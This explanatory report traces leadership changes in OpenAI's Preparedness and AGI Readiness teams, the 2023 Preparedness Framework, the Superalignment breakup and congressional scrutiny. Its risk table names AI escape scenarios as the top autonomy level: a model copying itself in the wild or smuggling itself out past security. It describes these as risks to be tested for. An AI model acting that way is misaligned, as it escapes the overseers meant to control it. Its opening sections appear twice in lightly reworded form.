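# Leadership Turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness and AGI Readiness Teams, 2024–2026

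## What OpenAI's Preparedness and AGI Readiness teams were for

OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT. Its founders created it as a nonprofit, with the mission of developing advanced artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, and later added a for-profit company beneath it. In mid-2024 the nonprofit's board still sat over the business that sold ChatGPT, and it could hire, fire and evaluate the chief executive, Sam Altman, a power that came up again in the trial testimony covered in Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The board had used that power in November 2023, when it fired Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Altman was back in less than a week. (The structure has changed since. OpenAI completed a for-profit conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI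 Chat With Musk*, and the co-founder Elon Musk took the company to court. His lawyers argued there, as told in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves.)

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested the company's most capable models for the ability to help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. OpenAI used the results, under a set of rules, to decide which models it could release. The AGI Readiness team did policy research and advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for more capable AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's stated goal, which is roughly a single system as smart as any person. Between July 2024 and July 2026, Preparedness had three heads and went about ten months without a publicly named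 one. OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024.

### How OpenAI divided its safety work in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work mostly by how far off the risks were. As of that December, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the Safety Systems team handled misuse of models already in use, the Superalignment team worked on controlling future models smarter than humans, and the Preparedness team covered models OpenAI was building or about to build.

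OpenAI launched Superalignment, the most public of these groups, in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The company said at the time that it had no way to steer a superintelligent system or stop it from going rogue, and it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

Preparedness came a few months later. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team, led by Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor Aleksander Madry, that would "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks" from frontier models, meaning models beyond the best that existed. OpenAI asked the team to study how dangerous these systems are when someone sets out to misuse them, and what thieves could do with a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The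 team would also write and maintain a policy on how OpenAI develops risky models. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, someone recruiting for colleagues at the company called it the main team for testing and forecasting catastrophic risk, and thought it would be among the most important at OpenAI for reducing the risk from AGI.

The Preparedness team began in October 2023, though Obsolete, a Substack newsletter on AI and capitalism, dates it to December. OpenAI presented the team alongside its contributions to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, and AGORA's archive entry for the company's summit update, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, is dated 26 October 2023. Madry was already using his title by 6 December, when he submitted a *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a US Senate forum. The December date probably comes from the team's rulebook,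 which OpenAI published later that month.

### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework covers only catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research. Each category has four levels. Low means roughly that the model adds nothing worrying to what people can already do. The table paraphrases the other three levels.

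| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks take | Finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Finds working, previously unknown exploits of every severity in any software without human help, or invents and runs new attacks given only a goal |
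| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets someone with basic training, such as one introductory biology course, make a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or lets anyone make a known one, or does the whole engineering job itself through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper | Matches a person able to shift opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
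| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small test project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on real production code, a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or smuggles itself out past current security, or does AI research with no human involved |

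OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. It also kept a fifth category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had listed. To find some, it ran a public contest that offered ten winners $25,000 each in credits. About 70% of entrants worried about persuasion.

Each model gets two scores in each category, one before mitigation and one after. A mitigation is any safeguard that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse or limiting who gets access. For the first score, the team tests the worst version of the model it knows how to make, without safeguards. It writes prompts to draw out the dangerous ability and fine-tunes copies for the particular misuse. For the second score, the team runs the same tests on the safeguarded model, again trying for the worst case. OpenAI promised to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective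 computing power more than doubled.

The framework includes a sample scorecard whose percentages are placeholders, but it shows the kinds of tests OpenAI had in mind. In one, trained biologists write instructions for making a dangerous agent, some with a search engine and some with a search engine plus GPT, and the team compares their success. Another tests whether employees hand over their login details in response to phishing emails written by the model. A third tests whether the model can buy itself server space when given tools.

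Three limits hang on the scores, and the worst category decides each of them:

- If any score before mitigation reaches High, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must tighten security so that nobody can steal the model and strip off its safeguards.
- OpenAI may deploy a model only if every score after mitigation is Medium or lower.
- OpenAI may develop a model further only if every score after mitigation is High or lower. Work that makes the model safer can go on regardless.

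If a model scores Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also requires dependable evidence that it will not start Critical-level tasks that nobody asked for.

The Preparedness team runs the evaluations, keeps the scorecard and proposes changes to the thresholds. It sends a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff from across the company. The SAG weighs the evidence and recommends what to do, and its chair passes each case up with a draft decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and the board can review and reverse the decision.

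Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair, in consultation with the board, and can act without the SAG. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". The Head of Preparedness has no vote or veto under these rules either, but did control the evidence, including which tests the team ran, how hard it pushed the model, and what went into the monthly report. OpenAI also planned for independent auditors to review the scores and safety drills at least once a year, partly to find out how the organisation would hold up against the pressures of its own business.

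OpenAI created the SAG in the first version of the framework, in December 2023, so Obsolete was mistaken when it reported in April 2025 that the second version "introduces" the group. OpenAI (2025), an update on the company's voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, described the SAG as an established body in February 2025, two months before the second version appeared. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, did make the group more prominent by having it oversee the framework itself, though leadership still accepts or rejects its advice.

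### One invented model under the rules

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model, M. The Preparedness team fine-tunes a copy for biology and gives it, without safeguards, to students who have taken one introductory course. The students can use M to draw up workable plans for making a known pathogen, but they fail with only a search engine. That result fits the definition of High for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk. M scores Medium in cybersecurity and persuasion and Low in autonomy, but one High score is enough to make it High overall.

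The team puts the score and the evidence in its monthly report. The SAG's chair accepts it and sends the case to the chief executive, with a copy to the board. The chief executive agrees that M is High. OpenAI now has to harden the security around M's weights, and it can't release M as it stands.

Engineers train M to refuse questions about weapons and put a filter on its answers. The team reruns the tests, and students who pose as vaccine researchers still get their plans, so M's score remains High after mitigation. OpenAI can't sell M but may keep training it, because High is within the limit for further development. The engineers then improve the filter and limit the biology functions to vetted laboratories, since OpenAI's text allows restricting access to trusted users as a mitigation. The score after mitigation falls to Medium, the SAG recommends release, the chief executive approves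 and the board lets the decision stand.

Some months later, the team forecasts that M's successor will reach Critical within half a year. The team can ask the SAG for a fast-track review. By the time the successor reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards strong enough to bring the score back to High, or stop making the model more capable.

The weak point is the step where the chief executive agreed that M was High. A change to the scorecard is itself one of the decisions that the SAG sends up to leadership. A chief executive who found the student trial unconvincing could leave M at Medium, and then none of the limits would apply. He would not have broken any rule. He would have settled a disputed measurement, which is a job the rules give him. (The limits do still do some work: it is harder to wave away a documented High than a general feeling of unease among staff, and the reports go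 to the board without the board having to ask.)

That leaves the board as the only body able to overrule him, and the events of 2023 give reason to doubt that a board is kept well informed. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in the Musk case that the directors had lacked confidence that they were well informed, according to Courthouse News. A month after the firing, OpenAI published the framework, which promised that the board would receive paperwork automatically.

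### What AGI Readiness did

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, described his job in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* as advising OpenAI's executives and board. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. Fortune (2024), reporting his departure that October, described the team's task similarly, as thinking about policies that would help the company and society prepare. The team had no scorecard or thresholds. Rosie Campbell, who worked on it in 2024, later testified that its members thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to Piedmont Exedra, they worried especially about concentrations of power, with a few companies controlling too much.

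The work went beyond advice. Brundage credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults before release, and with driving the first several system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a model on its safety tests and their results. His teams also published research on AI agents, frontier AI regulation and the governance of computing power. AGI Readiness included a group on the economics of AI until shortly before he left.

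The AGI Readiness team's formation date is less clear than that of Preparedness. Brundage joined OpenAI's policy staff as a research scientist, became Head of Policy Research, and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He writes that he led "Policy Research and then AGI Readiness" but doesn't date the change. OpenAI's December 2023 framework mentions Policy Research several times but never AGI Readiness. The new name therefore most likely dates from between December 2023 and October 2024, though the people and projects under it had been at OpenAI much longer.

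Under the same framework, Preparedness was to consult Policy Research, along with Safety Systems, Security and Superalignment, when it collected suggested safeguards and updated the scorecard. Brundage's team could contribute arguments or test results to that process and advise the chief executive directly, but it had no formal part in approving models. Closing such a team removes no step from the release procedure, and I expect it to mostly affect which questions executives and the board hear about.

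## What OpenAI's Preparedness and AGI Readiness teams were for

OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT. Its founders created it as a nonprofit, with the mission of developing advanced artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, and later added a for-profit company beneath it. In mid-2024 the nonprofit's board still sat over the business that sold ChatGPT. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, it could hire, fire and evaluate the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had used that power in November 2023, when it fired Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Altman was back in less than a week. (The structure has changed since. OpenAI completed a for-profit conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and the co-founder Elon Musk went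 to court to undo it. His lawyers argued, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the founding mission and enriched themselves.)

The Preparedness team tested OpenAI's most capable models for the ability to help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. OpenAI applied a set of rules to the results to determine which models it could release. The AGI Readiness team did policy research and advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for more capable AI. OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a single system as smart as any person. Between July 2024 and July 2026, Preparedness had three heads and went about ten months without a publicly named one. OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024.

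### How OpenAI divided its safety work in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work mostly by how far off the risks were. Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes three teams as of that December. Safety Systems handled misuse of models already in use, Preparedness covered models OpenAI was building or about to build, and Superalignment worked on safety for future models smarter than humans.

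Superalignment was the most public of these groups. OpenAI launched it in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The company said it had no way to steer a superintelligent system or stop it from going rogue, and it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

Preparedness came a few months later. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced that Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead a new team to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks" from frontier models, meaning models more capable than the best that existed. OpenAI asked how dangerous these systems would be if someone misused them deliberately, and what thieves could do with a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team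 would also write and maintain a policy on how OpenAI develops risky models. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, someone recruiting for colleagues at the company called it the main team for testing and forecasting catastrophic risk.

The Preparedness team began in October 2023, though Obsolete, a Substack newsletter on AI and capitalism, dates it to December. OpenAI presented the team alongside its contributions to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, and AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an archive entry for the company's summit update, is dated 26 October 2023. Madry was already using the title by 6 December, when he submitted his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a US Senate forum. The December date probably comes from the team's rulebook, which OpenAI published later that month.

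### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, sets rules for catastrophic risks only. OpenAI defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources or do AI research. Each category has four levels. Low means roughly that the model adds nothing worrying to what people can already do. The table paraphrases the other three levels.

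| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks take | Finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | Finds working, previously unknown exploits of every severity in any software without human help, or invents and runs new attacks given only a goal |
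| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets someone with basic training, such as one introductory biology course, make a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or lets anyone make a known one, or does the whole engineering job itself through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper | Matches a person able to shift opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
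| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small test project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on real production code, a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or smuggles itself out past current security, or does AI research with no human involved |

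OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to revise them. It also had a fifth category for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet identified, and ran a public contest to find some, awarding $25,000 in credits to each of ten winners. About 70% of the entrants worried about persuasion.

Each model gets two scores in each category, one before mitigation and one after. Mitigations are safeguards that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse requests or limiting who gets access. For the first score, the team tests the worst version of the model it knows how to make, with no safeguards in place. It writes prompts to draw out the dangerous ability and fine-tunes copies of the model for the particular misuse. For the second score, the team runs the same tests on the model with its safeguards, again trying for the worst case. OpenAI promised to run tests before, during and after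 training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled.

The framework includes a sample scorecard. Its percentages are placeholders, but it gives a good idea of the tests OpenAI had in mind. In one, trained biologists write instructions for making a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with GPT as well, and the team compares their success. For persuasion, the model writes phishing emails, and the team counts how many employees hand over their login details. For autonomy, the team gives the model tools and checks whether it can buy itself server space.

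Three limits hang on the scores, and the worst category decides each of them:

- If any score before mitigation reaches High, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must tighten security so that nobody can steal the model and strip off its safeguards.
- OpenAI may deploy a model only if every score after mitigation is Medium or lower.
- OpenAI may develop a model further only if every score after mitigation is High or lower. Work that makes the model safer can go on regardless.

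If a model scores Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also requires dependable evidence that the model will not start Critical-level tasks that nobody asked for.

The Preparedness team runs the evaluations, keeps the scorecard and proposes changes to the thresholds. It sends a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff from across the company. The SAG weighs the evidence and recommends what to do, and its chair sends each case with a draft decision to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who decides. The board can review and reverse the decision.

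Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair, in consultation with the board, and can act without the SAG, so the group has no ability to "filibuster". The Head of Preparedness has no vote or veto under these rules either. The post carried influence over the evidence: which tests the team ran, how hard it pushed the model, and what went into the monthly report. OpenAI planned to have independent auditors review the scores. It also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to find out how the organisation would hold up against the pressures of its own business.

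OpenAI created the SAG in the first version of the framework, in December 2023, although Obsolete incorrectly reported in April 2025 that the second version "introduces" it. OpenAI (2025), a February update on the company's voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, described the SAG as an established body two months before the second version appeared. The group is more prominent in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, which has it oversee the framework itself, while leadership still accepts or rejects the group's advice.

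### One invented model under the rules

Suppose OpenAI has just finished training a model, M. The Preparedness team fine-tunes a copy for biology, without safeguards, and gives it to students who have taken one introductory course. The students draw up workable plans for making a known pathogen with M's help, but fail with a search engine alone. That fits the definition of High for CBRN. M scores Medium in cybersecurity and persuasion and Low in autonomy, but its overall rating is High because the highest category score sets it.

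The team puts the score and the evidence in its monthly report. The SAG's chair accepts it and sends the case to the chief executive, with a copy to the board. The chief executive agrees that M is High. OpenAI now has to harden the security around M's weights, and it can't release M in its current form.

Engineers train M to refuse questions about weapons and put a filter on its answers. When the team reruns the tests, students posing as vaccine researchers still get their plans, so M is still rated High after mitigation. OpenAI can't sell it but may keep training it, since High is within the limit for further development. The engineers then improve the filter and open the biology functions only to vetted laboratories (OpenAI's text allows restricting access to trusted parties as a mitigation). The score after mitigation falls to Medium, the SAG recommends release, the chief executive approves,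 and the board lets the decision stand.

Some months later, the team forecasts that M's successor will reach Critical within half a year. The team can ask the SAG for a fast-track review. By the time the successor reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards strong enough to bring the score back to High. Without them, it has to stop making the model more capable.

The weak point is the step where the chief executive agreed that M was High. A change to the scorecard is itself one of the decisions that the SAG sends up to leadership. A chief executive who found the student trial unconvincing could leave M at Medium, and then none of the limits would apply. He would not have broken any rule. He would have settled a disputed measurement, which is a job the rules give him. (The limits do still do some work: it is harder to wave away a documented High than a general unease among staff, and the reports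 go to the board without the board having to ask.)

That leaves the board as the only body able to overrule him, and the events of 2023 raise doubts about how much the board gets to see. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in the Musk case that the directors had not been confident that they were well informed, according to Courthouse News. A month after the firing, OpenAI published the framework, in which it promised to send the board documents automatically.

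### What AGI Readiness did

AGI Readiness, which had no scorecard or thresholds, was led by Miles Brundage. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. Fortune (2024), reporting his departure that October, described the team's task as thinking about policies that would help the company and society prepare. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team in 2024, later testified that its job was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, the team worried especially about too much power being concentrated in a few companies.

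The teams Brundage led did more than give advice. He credits them with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and with driving the first several system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. OpenAI also began publishing Preparedness results with its model launches, and its own list of these, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, starts with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Brundage's teams also published research on the regulation of frontier AI, AI agents and the governance of computing power. Until shortly before he left, AGI Readiness included a group on the economics of AI.

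It is less clear when OpenAI formed the AGI Readiness team than when it formed Preparedness. Brundage joined OpenAI's policy staff as a research scientist, then became Head of Policy Research and later Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He writes of having led "Policy Research and then AGI Readiness" but doesn't date the change. OpenAI's December 2023 framework refers to Policy Research more than once but never mentions AGI Readiness. The new name therefore most likely dates from between December 2023 and October 2024, though much of the work under it was much older.

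Under the same framework, Preparedness was to consult Policy Research, along with Safety Systems and Superalignment, when it collected suggested safeguards and updated the scorecard. Brundage's team could contribute arguments or test results, and he could advise the chief executive directly, but the team had no formal part in approving models. Closing such a team therefore removes no step from the release procedure, though it could affect which questions reach executives and the board.

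### May 2024: the end of Superalignment and a new board committee

Superalignment lasted less than a year. As a board member, Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, which he then publicly regretted. He never came back to work after Altman's return, and in mid-May 2024 he announced he was leaving. Leike resigned the same week. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

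Leike also complained that his team had been short of computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. They said Superalignment drew on the ordinary quarterly budget and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

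Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the promise is read. The company had pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or one or two percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was not yet behind in May 2024, ten months in, though it had just disbanded the team that was supposed to get the rest. The routine refusals are harder to explain away. Kahn's sources were anonymous and feared for their jobs or their shares, but Leike said much the same under his own name. The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the trouble got worse after the failed firing, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, and one said it had been there from the start.

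Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in their reply, but they wanted to put more emphasis on tight feedback and rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing, and less on theories about how to make later models safe. OpenAI also said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this defence seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Preparedness was already responsible for testing models under development, so the new emphasis made that team more important.

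On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's post, the board created a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions and had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. The company announced in the same notice that it had begun training its next frontier model. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) describes Altman as leading the committee, but OpenAI's notice lists Bret Taylor as chair and Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the other directors on it. Five staff members also joined, including Madry, the Head of Preparedness, and Lilian Weng, the head of Safety Systems.

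Fortune (2024), covering the announcement, pointed out that Altman's seat could draw scrutiny after what Leike had said. Under the December framework, Altman was the default decision-maker on every model and the board was the check on him, yet he now sat on the committee that advised the board on safety. He stayed on it until September, when OpenAI announced a new chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. Madry's seat raised a similar but smaller problem, since the processes under review included his own team's. By the time the 90 days ran out in late August, he no longer had the job that had put him on the committee. The Information reported that OpenAI had moved him in July to research on reasoning.

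## Aleksander Madry's move off Preparedness, July 2024

In mid-July 2024, OpenAI moved Madry from the Preparedness team, which he had founded and led for about nine months, to a research job on AI reasoning. He was on leave from MIT, where, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and helped lead a forum on AI policy. The Information, which broke the news, called him a "onetime ally" of Altman in its headline.

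### From the staff announcement to Altman's post

The Information reported on Tuesday 23 July that OpenAI's leaders had told employees about Madry's move the week before. CNBC confirmed the move with its own unnamed sources and reported that the decision came less than a week before Monday 22 July, the date of a letter about safety that five senators sent to Altman. If OpenAI announced the move on a working day, the two reports place it between 16 and 19 July.

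Madry's reassignment became public on July 23. In Reuters' first story, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, Kaur relayed The Information's report and noted that neither OpenAI nor Madry had responded. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024) was published at 4:38 pm and updated at 7:15 pm. The updated version opens with a post by Altman on X confirming that Madry had moved to a new project. Altman therefore probably posted because the story was already out. Obsolete later wrote that OpenAI had moved Madry without a public announcement, which is fair for the days before July 23 but overlooks Altman's post.

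### Whether the new job was bigger or smaller

OpenAI described the move as a promotion of sorts. Its leaders told employees that Madry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization", and a spokesperson repeated this to Kaur and Biswas, who wrote the updated Reuters story. Altman called the project "new and v(very) important". OpenAI also told CNBC that Madry would still do core AI safety work. (The spokesperson told Reuters that Preparedness helps evaluate the "artificial general intelligence readiness" of models. This was a description of the testing team, and Brundage's AGI Readiness team was a separate group.)

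The Information, citing one unnamed person who had seen the internal announcement, reported that Madry's new job did not appear to be nearly as prominent as his old one. CNBC's sources said OpenAI had "removed" Madry, a harsher word than anyone at the company used in public, but they did not compare the two jobs.

These accounts can be reconciled, because a researcher can have more people, computing power or influence over the next model and still be less visible than the named head of a safety team. OpenAI's phrase could mean a role bigger than running Preparedness, or only that Madry would do more research than before. Altman and the spokesperson gave no title, headcount or reporting line, any of which would help to settle this. It is clear that Madry left Preparedness, that two named colleagues took over, and that OpenAI wanted him on a research project, but the claim that he lost standing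 rests on one person's reading of an announcement.

In April 2025, a former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Madry's reassignment had been particularly alarming because he had at one point been the only person in a safety job at OpenAI who was "empowered at all". If this is accurate, it was most likely after Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Madry's formal position gives the claim some support, since the Head of Preparedness controlled the tests behind OpenAI's release decisions.

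The former employee's word "only" is harder to accept. Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems throughout this period and sat with Madry on the Safety and Security Committee. John Schulman, a co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, was also on the committee. The former employee may have meant that neither of them could change a decision, but the quotation in Obsolete doesn't cover this. The claim is one person's judgment, given nine months later, and it is consistent with the record but not proven by it.

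Madry did not immediately respond to Reuters, and nothing he said publicly at the time explains whether he had asked to move. He may have wanted to return to research, leaving the company with a vacancy to fill, or he may have been pushed out because someone had decided that a different person should control the evidence. The accounts from OpenAI and its anonymous employees are consistent with either explanation.

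### Three people in place of one

Altman announced that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". Quiñonero Candela, an OpenAI executive, had been in management since 2009. Weng already led Safety Systems, which looked after the models in use, so the appointment made her at least partly responsible for both current and future models.

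Responsibility for a model passes from one team to the other on the day OpenAI releases it, and a shared leader can make sure that whatever the testers found reaches the people who run the safeguards. But Preparedness did the scoring that decided whether OpenAI could release a model, and a leader who also answers for the safeguards has some reason to hope for a good score. OpenAI did not explain what it was unifying beyond the phrase in Altman's post, and there is no report that Weng influenced a score. The arrangement made review by the Safety Advisory Group and the board more important, because they were supposed to look at the evidence from outside the team.

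The Information named a third person, Tejal Patwardhan, an OpenAI researcher who, according to Obsolete, had graduated from Harvard in 2020. Kaur's first Reuters story cites one person familiar with the matter for the claim that Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. Obsolete later made the somewhat stronger claim that she managed "day-to-day operations", citing the same report by The Information. Altman did not mention her in the remarks Reuters quoted. If the report was right, the person most closely involved in the tests was no longer accountable to OpenAI's leadership for the team.

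Some coverage described the handover as temporary. Kaur and Biswas wrote that the two executives would take over "in the meanwhile", and Verdict wrote that Madry was leaving his role temporarily. Neither phrase comes from the Altman quotes they used, and Madry did not return to the job. Quiñonero Candela later listed himself on LinkedIn as the former Head of Preparedness.

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, within four months of the handover. By the following spring she had joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a July 2026 story about her successor, WIRED wrote that Weng had left to co-found the lab. Obsolete puts the lab's launch in 2025 and says she joined after leaving OpenAI, so her reason for resigning is less certain than where she went.

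Johannes Heidecke, who had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng at Safety Systems. Quiñonero Candela stayed with Preparedness. The two teams again had different leaders, and any unity Altman intended now depended on Heidecke and Quiñonero Candela working together.

The Safety and Security Committee also lost staff members. Besides Madry and Weng, they had included Schulman, head of security Matt Knight, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, in August. By the end of November, Weng had also left OpenAI and Madry had changed jobs, so only Knight and Pachocki still held the roles that had qualified them for the committee, or similar ones. It is unclear whether Madry kept his seat after July. Preparedness was still represented on the committee immediately after his move because Weng, who took over the team, was already a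 member.

### The senators' letter

Senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Peter Welch of Vermont, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine sent the letter of 22 July. CNBC called them a group of Democratic senators. The Hill's *Senators press OpenAI over safety concerns after whistleblower complaint* more accurately calls them "mostly Democratic", since King is an independent.

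They were responding to a few months of bad press for OpenAI. In June, current and former employees had published an open letter warning that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wrote that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this". In July, whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that the company had stopped staff from warning regulators about the risks of its technology.

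The text, published by the US Senate (2024), contains twelve questions, with answers due by 13 August. Several concern promises OpenAI had already made:

- whether it would honour its pledge to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and if not, what share it was devoting;
- how it planned to meet the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House in 2023.

The senators also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, which bar employees from criticising the company after they leave, and to drop any terms that could penalise people for speaking out, for example by blocking them from selling their shares. They wanted to know how staff could raise safety concerns and what happened to those concerns afterwards.

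In their remaining questions, the senators asked how OpenAI guarded its models against theft, whether independent experts could test its systems before release, and whether it would give US government agencies its next foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to test before deployment. They also asked what misuse it had seen after its most recent launches, and how large a problem had to be before its monitoring would probably catch it.

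OpenAI answered on 31 July, almost two weeks early. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would uphold the 20% pledge over multiple years. He said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, and he pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee and its ongoing review. In a post on X, which NDTV (2024) dates to 1 August, Altman said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next foundation model. This partly answered the senators' question about government testing, but they had asked for a commitment and the agreement was still being negotiated.

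OpenAI's answer on computing power deserves some caution. It had made the original promise with Superalignment, a team that no longer existed. Bloomberg describes the renewed pledge as covering "safety-related research", a category OpenAI could define for itself. Madry's new job shows how broad that definition might be. Work on reasoning makes models more capable, yet OpenAI told CNBC that he would be doing core safety work in his new project. He may well have been, but the senators could not tell from the pledge whether such work would count towards the 20%.

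On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about whistleblowers (Warren and Trahan, 2024). According to CapEdge, they asked for more detail on OpenAI's reply to the five senators, including on the "Integrity Line" the company had set up for employees to report concerns.

### Whether the letter and the move were connected

CNBC's summary mentioned Madry's reassignment alongside the senators' letter, and Obsolete wrote that the reassignment had come "just days before" the letter. OpenAI had moved Madry by 19 July and the senators wrote on 22 July, so the letter could have prompted the move only if OpenAI knew it was coming, and nobody has reported that it did.

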